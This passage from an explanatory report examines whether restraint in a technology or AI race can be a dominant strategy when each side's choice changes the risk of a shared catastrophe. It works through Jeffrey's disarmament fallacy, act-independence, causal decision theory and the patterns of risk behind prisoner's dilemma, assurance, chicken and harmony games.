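# Is restraint best whatever the other side does, if each side's choice changes the risk of a shared catastrophe?

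## What does it mean to say that restraint is best whatever the other side does?

A dominance argument recommends one option over another because it gives a better result whatever else turns out to be true. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose without knowing all the facts, and to game theory, which extends that study to choices whose results depend on what other people choose. People also make dominance arguments, usually without using the name, about rivals who can each arm or disarm, build a dangerous technology or leave it alone, or pay for safety or skip it. In such cases, this report refers to pressing ahead as "racing" and holding back as "restraint".

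The more familiar argument favours racing. If they hold back, we get ahead by racing; if they press on, we must race to avoid falling behind; so we are better off racing whatever they do. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes an early example, a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line to Seistan, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money but would at least be no worse off. Nicholson concluded in favour of building. Jervis objects that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, so the memorandum does not compare Britain's options if Russia holds back. People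 now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher who rejects the argument, summarises it as the claim that "if we don't build it, then they will", and that this would be worse.

The same form of argument can support the opposite conclusion, that restraint is best. If they hold back, our racing would create a danger that nobody else is creating, and if they race, ours would add to the danger, so we are better off holding back whatever they do. This argument depends on the possibility of a shared catastrophe, a disaster that harms every party, whoever caused it. *The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), an essay that presents a game-theory paper by Roussel and colleagues, contrasts a missile or a warhead, which mainly harms the enemy, with an artificial superintelligence that escapes control and threatens its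 builder as much as the rival. The essay claims only that restraint serves a state's own interest under certain conditions. One bolder version is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's disarmament example, in which a country does better without nuclear weapons whether war comes or peace lasts.

### Options, states and payoffs

Decision theorists lay out a choice as a table. Each row is an option the chooser has. Each column is a state, a way the world might be that affects the result. The states must cover every possibility, and no two can hold at once. Each cell contains a payoff, or utility, which is a number for how much the chooser values the result of that option in that state. *A Brief Introduction to the Basics of Game Theory* (Smead 2013) explains that this number reflects whatever the chooser cares about, so a payoff need not be selfish.

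*Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the method with an umbrella. Taking it is worth 0 in the rain and −1 on a dry day, when it is a nuisance. Leaving it at home is worth −10 in the rain and 0 on a dry day. To compare the two options, the chooser needs a probability for each state. An option's expected utility, or expected payoff, is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of the state in which it occurs. With a 0.3 chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −0.7 and leaving it has −3, so the chooser should take it. The choice depends on the forecast, and if the chance of rain is below one in eleven, the chooser should leave the umbrella at home.

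Suppose the umbrella weighed nothing, so that carrying it on a dry day also came to 0. Taking it would then do better in the rain and equally well in the dry, so it would be at least as good as leaving it behind, whatever the chance of rain. One option weakly dominates another when it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. It strictly dominates the other when it does better in every state.

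A dominance argument doesn't require the chooser to know any probabilities, which is why Smead recommends looking for dominance when they are unknown. The chooser also needs to know only which results are better, not how much better. Two officials who disagree sharply about the likelihood of war can therefore accept the same dominance argument, as long as they rank the results the same way.

In a game, the other party's choice takes the place of the state of the world. A best reply to a rival's choice is the option with the highest payoff against that choice. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. An option is strictly dominant if it is the only best reply to every choice the rival could make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points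 out that a player with such an option needs to know only its own payoffs, not the rival's motives or intelligence.

### Two rivals and a catastrophe

Two rival states can each race for a powerful technology or hold back. Suppose at first that the technology carries no danger. If both hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0. A state that races alone gains an edge worth 4, and the state that held back loses 6. If both race, the advantages cancel and each gets 0 again. The payoffs to either state are these:

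| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −6 |
| Race | 4 | 0 |

Leaving the catastrophe aside, a state whose rival holds back gets 4 from racing and 0 from restraint. If the rival races, the state gets 0 from racing and −6 from restraint. Racing therefore strictly dominates restraint. The private gain from racing, meaning the difference between these payoffs, is 4 against a restrained rival and 6 against a racing one, so the incentive to race is stronger when the rival races. Both states race, and each gets 0, the same as if both had held back.

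A shared catastrophe takes 100 off each side's payoff, on top of whatever it has won or lost in the race. That is 25 times the best prize on offer, and it means each percentage point of risk lowers a side's expected payoff by 1. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent when both race, 1 per cent when only one does, and zero when both hold back, a state that races alone now expects 3, and one that holds back alone expects −7. Each state expects −2 if both race and still gets 0 if both hold back. Racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does, since it gives a state 3 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, and −2 rather than −7 if the rival races. But both states would now prefer that neither raced.

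*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a game with a similar structure, although the risk is private to each player. In every round, unsafe play earns more than safe play whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players earn 2 each, while two safe players earn 1 each. Without the risk there is no dilemma, because both players are better off playing unsafe. Mutual safety gives the higher total only when the maximum risk exceeds about 13 per cent. In this game, as with the two states, the private payoffs alone do not determine what kind of conflict the parties are in.

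### Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game and chicken

Three orders of the four payoffs have standard names:

| Game | Results for each side, best to worst | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone; both hold back; both race; hold back alone | race | race |
| Assurance game | both hold back; race alone; both race; hold back alone | hold back | race |
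| Chicken | race alone; both hold back; hold back alone; both race | race | hold back |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, a research organisation that took up game theory partly for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both kept quiet than if they both confessed. Without the catastrophe, the two states are not quite in a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual racing and mutual restraint are worth the same to them. The small risks of 1 and 2 per cent make mutual restraint better for both than mutual racing, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma.

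The assurance game is also called the stag hunt or the trust dilemma. Jervis takes the hunting story from Rousseau: a group of men can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but he may still chase the rabbit for fear that someone else will misjudge the situation or give in to impulse. Neither choice is best whatever the others do, so a hunter again has to consider how likely they are to stay. In Smead's version, a share of the stag is worth 4, the safe alternative 3 and a failed hunt 0, so a hunter should stay at his post only if he is at least 75 per cent sure that his partner will too.

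In chicken, both sides do worst if both race. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* models a confrontation between two states this way, giving a state 4 for winning, 3 for the status quo, 2 for giving way and 1 for conflict. In the two equilibria, one state stands firm and the other yields. Each state would prefer to be the one standing firm, but a state that is sure its rival will stand firm should yield.

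Restraint is not dominant in any of these games. A dominant choice is best whatever the rival does, so restraint would have to be the best reply both to restraint, as it is in an assurance game, and to racing, as it is in chicken. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls a game that meets both conditions Harmony. Harmony is one of many possible games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which applies game theory to testing AI systems, counts 12 distinct symmetric games with two players and two options each.

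People who agree on most of the facts can still disagree about which game describes the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task, as a prisoner's dilemma. They give 4 to a side that races alone, 3 to each if neither races, 2 to each if both race and 0 to a side that holds back alone. They present these numbers in order to attack them, and warn that only the order matters. Abraham, Kavner and Moon use the same label in the title of their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, hold that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, given that states put their own survival first. The two games differ only in whether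 a side does better by racing alone or when neither side races, so the disagreement is over whether a state that knew for certain that its rival would hold back would still want to race.

All these classifications assume that each side has exactly two options. Adding a third can mean that a previously dominant option no longer dominates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player can also stay out of the game, for a payoff between those of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Defecting, the counterpart of racing, is then no longer dominant, because a player facing a defector does better by staying out.

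### Whatever they do, or whatever happens

"Whatever they do" and "whatever happens" can refer to different tables, though people who argue this way tend to treat the phrases as the same. A table's columns may be the rival's choices, or they may be outcomes such as war and peace, or catastrophe and no catastrophe. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a philosophy textbook, has one table of each kind. A prisoner's table has columns for the partner's confession and silence, and a student's has columns for passing and failing an exam.

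When the columns are the rival's choices, each cell covers a gamble, because any pair of choices may or may not lead to catastrophe. The entry is therefore an expected payoff, such as the −2 that two racing states expect at a 2 per cent risk. One option has strategic dominance over another if its expected payoff, including the risk of catastrophe, is higher whatever the rival chooses. Showing this doesn't require estimating how likely the rival is to race, but it does require estimating how likely the catastrophe is under each pair of choices and how bad it would be.

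When the columns are outcomes, the estimates drop out. Suppose that the rival is racing:

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | −6 | −106 |
| Race | 0 | −100 |

If the rival races, racing is better than restraint by 6 in both columns. If the rival holds back, racing is better by 4 in both (4 against 0, and −96 against −100). One option has statewise dominance over another if it gives a better result in every state on the list. With these columns, racing dominates restraint at any level of risk and however large the loss. Jeffrey's table also has outcomes for columns, war and peace, but there restraint gives the better result in each.

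*Why I Think Pause Is Impossible*, another forum post, calls pausing a "robustly dominated strategy" for any self-preserving actor, however dangerous that actor believes superintelligence to be. For the two states, a claim that strong would be correct in the table of outcomes, which includes no estimate of the danger, but in the table of the rival's choices, whether pausing is dominated would depend on those estimates.

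A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma shows how much the choice of columns can matter. Members of a group each decide whether to pay towards a benefit that all of them enjoy if enough of them pay. Suppose paying costs 3 and the benefit is worth 10. If the columns are "enough people pay" and "too few people pay", not paying is better by 3 in each, 10 against 7 and 0 against −3. The entry then redraws the table by how many *other* people pay. This adds a column in which the others are exactly one payer short, where paying gives 7 and not paying gives 0. Not paying is no longer better in every column, although the costs, the benefit and the options have not changed. In a large group, a member might reasonably ignore the new column as too rare to matter. Two rival powers have less reason to ignore it, since each is half of the group. The cases for one-sided restraint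 and for racing both depend on which of the two tables "whatever happens" refers to.

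## Why can the comparison not be made outcome by outcome?

Jeffrey set out the disarmament argument in order to explain what is wrong with it. It appears in *The Logic of Decision* (1965, second edition 1983), in a section with the title "Dominance, and a Fallacy". Some invented numbers illustrate the argument that a country should disarm because it does better without nuclear weapons in war and in peace alike:

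| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −80 | 10 |

Disarming is better by 20 in war and by 10 in peace, so it statewise dominates keeping the weapons. But suppose the weapons deter attack, so that the chance of war is 5 per cent with them and 30 per cent without them. Keeping them then has an expected payoff of −5, while disarming has an expected payoff of −17, because a 30 per cent chance of −80 outweighs a 70 per cent chance of 10. The country should therefore keep its weapons, even though disarming is better in both columns. The dominance argument compares war with war and peace with peace, but a believer in deterrence compares peace with the weapons to war without them, and keeping the weapons is better by 80 in that comparison.

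Jeffrey argues that the argument lacks a premise, which *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post about the book, quotes as "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed". The conditions here are war and peace. The dominant option is better if this premise holds, but without it the inference is invalid, even if everyone is confident about how the results rank.

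An advocate of disarmament can try to supply the premise. The blog post describes one attempt that Jeffrey considers, in which the advocate grants that weapons deter deliberate war but adds that they increase the chance of accidental war. Suppose the weapons cut the chance of deliberate war from 10 per cent to 2 and bring an 8 per cent chance of accidental war. War is then equally likely either way, and disarming has an expected payoff of 1, compared with −10 for keeping the weapons. The conclusion now follows, but it depends on an estimate of two opposing effects, which a dominance argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

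The advocate of disarming doesn't need Jeffrey's premise that war is equally likely with or without weapons. If disarming made war less likely, the case for it would be stronger. Disarming can even make war somewhat more likely and still be the better choice. Given the payoffs in the table and a 5 per cent chance of war under arms, the country should disarm as long as the chance of war without weapons is below one in six. But calculating that limit requires the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

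### The same mistake in favour of racing

In the technology race, a state whose rival holds back does better by racing in both columns of the table of outcomes:

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −100 |
| Race | 4 | −96 |

Suppose the danger is greater than the 1 or 2 per cent in the earlier example, so that racing alone raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 10 per cent. A state that races has a 90 per cent chance of a payoff of 4 and a 10 per cent chance of −96, so its expected payoff is −6. A state that holds back gets 0. Racing is therefore the worse choice even though it dominates in the table, for the same reason that keeping the weapons could be the better choice in Jeffrey's case.

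The fallacy favours restraint in one example and racing in the other because the private gain from racing has a different sign in each. Jeffrey's country is worse off with weapons in both war and peace, so its private gain from arming is negative. The state in the technology race gains 4 from racing whether or not the catastrophe happens. In both tables, comparing outcomes within a column holds the disaster fixed and so measures only this private gain. The marginal risk, the amount by which racing raises the probability of the disaster, doesn't appear in any cell.

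In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright discuss an abstract payoff table from the philosopher Robert Nozick. The first act gives 10 in one state and 4 in the other, while the second gives 8 and 3, so the first act dominates because it gives more in each state. They then consider what happens if the choice of act affects which state obtains. In the extreme case, the first act always brings about the second state and the second act always brings about the first. The chooser is then deciding between 4 and 8, and should take the dominated act.

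### What it means for a state to be independent of an act

Jeffrey's missing premise is a form of act-independence, the condition that the chosen option does not change which of the listed states obtains, or how probable each is. The usual classroom illustration is a student deciding whether to study for an exam. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents his reasoning, studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and it is also wasted effort if he is going to fail, so he should not study. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, attaches numbers to a student who reasons the same way:

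| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1, with probability 0.9 | −8, with probability 0.1 |
| Don't study | 5, with probability 0.2 | −2, with probability 0.8 |

Not studying is better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails. Yet her expected utility is 0.1 if she studies and −0.6 if she doesn't, because studying makes her far more likely to pass.

The chapter distinguishes three meanings of "independent". A state is logically independent of an act if the state can obtain or fail to obtain whether or not the agent performs the act. It is probabilistically independent if its probability given that the agent performs the act is the same as its overall probability. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains.

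The student's columns are logically independent of her options, since some people study and fail, and others pass without studying. They are not independent in either of the other senses. The same is true of the columns for catastrophe and no catastrophe. A state can race and avoid catastrophe, and a catastrophe after mutual restraint is logically possible, even if the example gives it a probability of zero. This logical independence may be why the mistake is easy to make, because it allows a sensible number in every cell, and nothing in the table shows that the choice of row affects the chance of each column.

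Logical independence is clearly too weak for a dominance argument. Decision theorists disagree about which of the stronger conditions to require, and they usually argue about it using Newcomb's problem, where an option is a sign of a state that it does nothing to cause. Joyce (2009) observes that the choice between the two conditions often makes no difference, and it makes none here. A country that races causes some of the danger by building the weapon or technology that may go wrong, so an observer who learned that it was racing would also think a catastrophe more likely. The columns therefore fail both conditions, and neither side in the dispute can accept the dominance argument.

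### The air-raid fatalist

The philosopher Michael Dummett discussed a similar argument in 1964, and Robert Stalnaker took it up in 1975. Charlow quotes Stalnaker's version in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*. A man caught in an air raid in wartime Britain reasons that he will either be killed or not. If he is going to be killed, he will be killed even if he takes precautions, so they will be ineffective. If he is not going to be killed, he will survive even if he neglects them, so they are unnecessary. He concludes that precautions are pointless either way.

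Stalnaker's diagnosis depends on the difference between a valid inference, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, and one that is only reasonable. If a conclusion follows validly from each of two cases, and one of the cases must hold, the conclusion holds. But "precautions are pointless" does not follow validly from "I will be killed". The man may find the inference reasonable, perhaps because he pictures a bomb that would have killed him wherever he was, but his supposition also covers a death he could have avoided by going to the shelter. Stalnaker's point is that a reasonable inference in each case doesn't make the overall inference reasonable. Charlow notes that the other half of the argument also has a weakness, since a man who takes precautions and survives may owe his life to them.

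Charlow doubts that this diagnosis covers every such argument, and gives the example of deciding to quit smoking in 2013. Charlow enjoyed smoking, and so preferred smoking without cancer to not smoking without cancer, and thought the worst result would be to quit and get cancer anyway. "If I get cancer, it's better to smoke" and "If I don't get cancer, it's better to smoke" are then both true as reports of those preferences. Charlow did not have to infer them from a supposition, as the fatalist did. The conclusion that it is better to smoke is still plainly false.

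Philosophers of language disagree about which step to reject. Charlow treats the case as an apparent counterexample to modus ponens, the rule for inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*", and argues that the rule is reliable only when the agent has framed the decision with independent states. Charlow also describes an analysis by Cantwell on which the two premises are false, because smoking can cause cancer and so its possible results include some very bad ones. Nobody in the dispute defends the conclusion, and both Charlow and Cantwell attribute the problem to a failure of independence.

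"If the catastrophe comes, it will be better to have raced" can mislead in the same way. The table shows that this is true if it means that, of two states that both suffer the catastrophe, the one that raced is 4 better off. But the argument for racing depends on a different meaning, that the prospect of a catastrophe gives a state a reason to race. The table doesn't support that, because the catastrophe may be coming only if the state races.

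### The sure-thing principle

All these arguments resemble a rule that many decision theorists accept. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election will affect its value. The man decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was. Savage concluded that he should buy without waiting for the result. This is the sure-thing principle: if someone would prefer an option on learning that an event will happen, and also on learning that it won't, they should prefer it now.

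One man's purchase of a property does not decide a presidential election, but racing can change the risk of a catastrophe. If we overlook this difference and replace the election with the catastrophe, the sure-thing principle seems to recommend racing. Savage's theory assumes that the choice does not change how likely each state is. As Schmidtz and Wright explain, he attached probabilities to the columns of the table, so each state has a single probability that applies to every row. His framework cannot express the thought that war is 5 per cent likely if we arm and 30 per cent likely if we don't. The principle was therefore never meant for columns such as war and peace, or catastrophe and no catastrophe, and the failure of the disarmament argument is no evidence against it.

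Jeffrey changed the framework instead. In his theory, each cell has its own probability, which is that of the state given the act in that row. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, reports that the system was originally meant to handle states that depend on acts without using the notion of cause. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* counts this as an improvement on Savage. In a later chapter, *Decision*, Jeffrey defines the desirability of an act as its expected utility conditional on the act. This is the calculation that gave −6 for racing and 0.1 for studying.

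With Jeffrey's method, a state can keep the columns "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" and still reach the right answer, as long as it doesn't treat a better result in each column as decisive. When the probabilities are the same in both rows, the dominant option comes out best, so the method agrees with the dominance argument in the cases where Jeffrey thought it sound.

### Columns that the choice cannot change

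The alternative is to keep Savage's fixed probabilities and choose better columns. Schmidtz and Wright require anyone who uses dominance to divide up the possibilities so that the chosen action doesn't affect the probability of any column. One option must still dominate under that division.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed suitable columns in 1981. He called them dependency hypotheses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes each as a full account of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. In the race there are four such hypotheses about the catastrophe. It may come whatever we do, only if we race, only if we hold back, or not at all. Our choice determines whether the catastrophe happens in the second and third cases, but it doesn't determine which of the four cases we are in. If the rival holds back, the payoffs are now these:

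| | Catastrophe either way | Only if we race | Only if we hold back | No catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | −100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Race | −96 | −96 | 4 | 4 |

Racing is better by 4 in the first and last columns and by 104 in the third, but restraint is better by 96 in the second, so neither option has statewise dominance. In the third column, restraint causes a disaster, which could happen if, for instance, the race would have produced a defence against some other danger. Even if that is impossible and the column is deleted, neither option dominates, because racing is still better in the first and last columns and restraint in the second.

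Dominance returns only if the state can rule out some of the columns. Racing dominates only if the state can rule out the second column, where its racing causes a catastrophe that restraint would have avoided. Restraint dominates only if the state can rule out the other three, so that it is certain racing leads to a catastrophe and restraint prevents it. In the example, the second column has a probability of 10 per cent and the last has 90 per cent, which again gives racing −6 and restraint 0.

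With the same repair, disarming no longer dominates in Jeffrey's example. Disarming is better if war would come either way, if peace would last either way, or if war would come only to an armed country, but keeping the weapons is better (0 against −80) if war would come only to a disarmed one. People mean this last possibility when they say that deterrence works, and the original table of war and peace has no column for it.

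Let *b* be the probability that catastrophe comes only if we race, and *c* the probability that it comes only if we hold back. Racing brings the prize of 4 in every column, but it loses an extra 100 in the second column and avoids a loss of 100 in the third. Its expected advantage over restraint is therefore 4 − 100(*b* − *c*). The difference *b* − *c* is the marginal risk, the chance of catastrophe if we race minus the chance if we hold back. The state must estimate this difference, but it doesn't need a separate probability for each column.

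One complication is that there may be no fact about what would have happened under the option the state doesn't take. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry raises this problem with a coin that nobody tosses. It may be neither true nor false that the coin would have landed heads. An accident in a risky laboratory may be a matter of chance in the same way. Brian Skyrms's version of causal decision theory avoids the problem by using columns for the factors that the agent can't influence and leaving the chances of everything else inside the cells. For a technology race, such a factor might be how dangerous the technology is:

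| | Racing adds no risk | Racing adds 10 points of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | −6 |

Schmidtz and Wright similarly redraw a table about smoking. If the columns are getting cancer and not getting it, smoking is better in both. If they are "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking doesn't cause cancer", smoking is better only in the second. The new table doesn't settle whether to smoke, but it shows that the decision depends on whether smoking causes cancer. The state's decision likewise depends on whether racing is dangerous. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks the probability that racing is dangerous is more than 40 per cent.

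### A weaker kind of dominance

A defender of restraint might hope to use another form of dominance, first-order stochastic dominance, which doesn't require independent states. One option has this dominance over another if, for every level of payoff, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and a better chance for some level. The definition refers only to the chance of each result under each option, so it doesn't matter whether the option influenced those chances.

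Suppose one bet pays £10 if a coin lands heads and another pays £10 unless a die shows a six. The second bet doesn't statewise dominate the first, because only the first pays if the coin lands heads and the die shows a six. But the second does stochastically dominate the first, since it has a five in six chance of paying rather than one in two. Anyone who prefers more money to less should take the second bet, whatever the £10 is worth to them.

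For a state whose rival holds back, with the risk at zero under restraint and 10 per cent under racing, the chances are these:

| Chance of a payoff of at least | Hold back | Race |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 90% |
| −96 | 100% | 100% |

Restraint gives the better chance of avoiding the catastrophe, but only racing gives a chance of the prize, so neither dominates. Restraint lacks stochastic dominance as long as racing leaves any chance of winning 4 without a catastrophe, even if the risk is 99 per cent. The same is true against a rival that races, where the best possible payoff is 0 and only a state that also races can get it.

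Jeffrey's advocate of disarmament has a stronger case. The best result in that table, 10, comes from disarming and keeping the peace. If disarming makes war no more likely, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching some. Disarming then has stochastic dominance, even if the probabilities are not exactly equal. This defence fails wherever racing brings a private gain, because racing then offers the best result. In the technology race, racing would have stochastic dominance if it added no risk.

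Without either kind of dominance, the order of the results is no longer enough to determine the choice. Suppose the loss from the catastrophe is 10 rather than 100. The four results keep their order, from winning the race safely down to suffering the catastrophe after holding back, and the risk from racing is still 10 per cent. But racing now has an expected payoff of 3 instead of −6, so the state should race. Changing the probability can also reverse the answer. If the loss is 100 but racing adds only 2 percentage points of risk, racing has an expected payoff of 2.

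Two officials who rank the results the same way can therefore disagree about whether to race, because they differ on how bad the catastrophe would be or how much racing adds to its probability. They may still agree on restraint without deciding which estimate is correct. If the loss is 100, the prize is 4, and every estimate that either official takes seriously puts the added risk above 4 percentage points, restraint has the higher expected payoff on all of them. The officials do need a reason to exclude lower estimates.

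## When is restraint still best against every choice by the rival?

If the two officials agree that racing adds more than 4 percentage points of risk, they have settled what to do when the rival holds back, but not what to do when it races. When the rival races, the private gain from racing is 6 rather than 4. The rival has also already created some danger, and our racing may add a lot to it or nothing. Restraint is strategically dominant only if it gives the higher expected payoff in both cases.

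Let *p*₀ be the probability of catastrophe if neither side races, *p*₁ the probability if exactly one side does, and *p*₂ the probability if both do. Let *L* be each side's loss from the catastrophe. Suppose for now that each side's gains and losses from the race stand even if the catastrophe happens. This section uses the invented payoffs of the two rival states, and all the arithmetic about those states below is calculated from these payoffs, not taken from a published model.

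Against a rival that holds back, a state expects −*p*₀*L* from restraint and 4 − *p*₁*L* from racing. Restraint is better when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* > 4.

Against a rival that races, the state expects −6 − *p*₁*L* from restraint and −*p*₂*L* from racing. Restraint is better when

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) × *L* > 6.

Restraint is strictly dominant if and only if the marginal risk from racing, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the private gain from racing against each choice the rival could make. With a loss of 100, racing has to add more than 4 percentage points of risk when the rival holds back and more than 6 when the rival races. The overall level of risk does not affect this condition. A state that thinks catastrophe is 50 per cent likely whatever it does has no reason to hold back because of that risk, while a state that puts the risk at 10 per cent may have a good reason if its own racing accounts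 for all of it.

The loss from being left behind appears only in the condition for a racing rival, and only because racing would prevent it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses a similar choice for two parties who could each set off recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one. He sets a party's payoff from the other's project at zero, and remarks that a positive or negative number would not affect the argument. That is correct for his game, because a party gets this payoff whether or not it starts its own project. In the race between the two states, a state that races avoids the loss of 6, so all of that loss counts in favour of racing.

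### Four patterns of risk

Whether both conditions hold depends on how the dangers from the two sides combine. Only the probabilities change between rows of the table below. The prizes, the options and the loss of 100 stay the same.

| How the danger arises | Risk if none, one or both race | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
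| Independent dangers of 10% | 0, 10, 19% | 0 | −6 | −16 | −19 | Restraint dominates |
| One racer is enough | 0, 10, 10% | 0 | −6 | −16 | −10 | Assurance game |
| Danger only if both race | 0, 0, 10% | 0 | 4 | −6 | −10 | Chicken |
| Independent dangers of 2% | 0, 2, 3.96% | 0 | 2 | −8 | −3.96 | Prisoner's dilemma |

If the rival holds back, a side's best reply depends on whether it does better by also holding back or by racing alone. If the rival races, the best reply depends on whether the side does better by holding back alone or by racing too.

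Suppose the dangers are independent, as when two laboratories could each leak a pathogen for unrelated reasons. If each has a 10 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so the risk is 19 per cent. A state that races adds 10 percentage points of risk if its rival holds back and 9 if its rival races too. Both increases are larger than the conditions require. A state that holds back while its rival races does badly, at −16, but it would do worse, at −19, if it raced too.

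This is the game called Harmony in the introduction to the standard games. Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, calls it the privileged game and observes that it contains no social dilemma, because what is best for each party is also best for the group. That may be why it gets so little attention. When Arce and Sandler (2001) analyse problems such as disease control and pollution in *Transnational public goods*, they exclude any case in which contributing is always a dominant strategy, since no collective action problem would remain. Grace (2022) gives an everyday example of the game in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. People around the world eat hardly any sand, even without a treaty, because eating sand is bad for whoever does it. She suggests that people who are sufficiently pessimistic about AI should think of building some kinds of it in the same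 way.

In the "one racer is enough" pattern, a single racer creates the same 10 per cent risk, but a second racer adds none. This happens if the danger lies in the technology itself, so that either every project that uses it ends in disaster or none does. Conitzer gives the example of two tenants who both like candles and share a house that may be built of extremely flammable materials. If it is, one tenant's candles are enough to burn it down. A tenant living there alone would never light one. But if the other tenant is already lighting candles, abstaining doesn't make the house any safer, so the tenant might as well enjoy some too. Both tenants abstaining is an equilibrium, and so is both lighting candles.

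Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the worse equilibrium, since not lighting candles seems the natural default. His best explanation is habit. The tenants used to light tiny candles that never did any harm, and when the shops began to stock only large ones, each still expected the other to keep lighting candles. He thinks AI developers may be in a similar position, because they are used to one another pressing ahead with less ambitious systems.

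Economists call this way of combining efforts the weakest-link rule, a term from Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). His example, as Arce and Sandler retell it, is a dike around a circular island, where the lowest stretch determines every islander's safety. Nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch, just as neither state gains safety by holding back when the other races.

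Hirshleifer's best-shot rule is the reverse, with the greatest single effort determining the result for everyone. It fits the case where there is danger only if both sides race. For example, two automated warning systems could each mistake the other's alert for an attack. One system alone has nothing to react to, so either state can protect both by going without. Racing alone is then safe and brings the prize of 4, but joining a rival that is racing adds 10 points of risk for a private gain of only 6.

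If each side's racing carries an independent 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, the risks combine as they do in the case where restraint dominates, but they are too small to make restraint best. Racing adds 2 percentage points of risk if the rival is restrained and 1.96 if the rival races, and neither increase is enough to outweigh the private gain.

Conitzer obtains several of these games by varying one number. Each party gains 1 from starting a project, and each project does expected damage *r* to both parties. If the damage from two projects adds up, starting one is dominant at *r* = 1/4, and both parties are better off if both start than if neither does. At *r* = 3/4, starting is still dominant, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At *r* = 3/2, refraining is dominant. If a second project adds no damage, *r* = 3/2 instead gives the stag hunt of the flammable house. In terms of the two conditions,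 the private gain is 1 in both cases, but the damage that a second project adds falls from 3/2 to zero.

People who agree that a technology is very dangerous can therefore disagree about whether restraint is dominant, because they expect different things to go wrong. A second racer adds almost as much risk as the first if the danger is separate accidents, but adds none if the danger is a flaw that every project shares. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence to arrive can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe. This assumption gives the "one racer is enough" pattern, and so a stag hunt when the risk is high. In reply to a comment, the post's author accepts that restraint can become best whatever the rival does if a loser's system can also cause the catastrophe.

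Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies somewhere between damage that adds up and damage that doesn't. Suppose a state is sure that a single racer creates a 10 per cent risk, but gives probability *w* to the two projects sharing one flaw and otherwise thinks their dangers are independent. If its rival races, its own racing then adds an average of 9 × (1 − *w*) percentage points to the risk. This exceeds the 6 points needed to make restraint best only if *w* is below one third. A state that thinks a shared flaw is as likely as not should therefore hold back if its rival does and race if its rival does, even though it is sure how dangerous one project is.

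### When the catastrophe also takes the winnings

So far each state has kept its gain or loss from the race whatever happened. That fits an accident that costs everyone dearly and leaves the leader in the lead. It doesn't fit a disaster that destroys both states, after which neither has any use for an edge over the other. Suppose instead that the catastrophe leaves each side at −100, whatever it had won or lost before. The conditions for restraint to be best become

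(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × 100 > (1 − *p*₁) × 4

against a restrained rival, and

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) × 94 > (1 − *p*₂) × 6

against a racing one.

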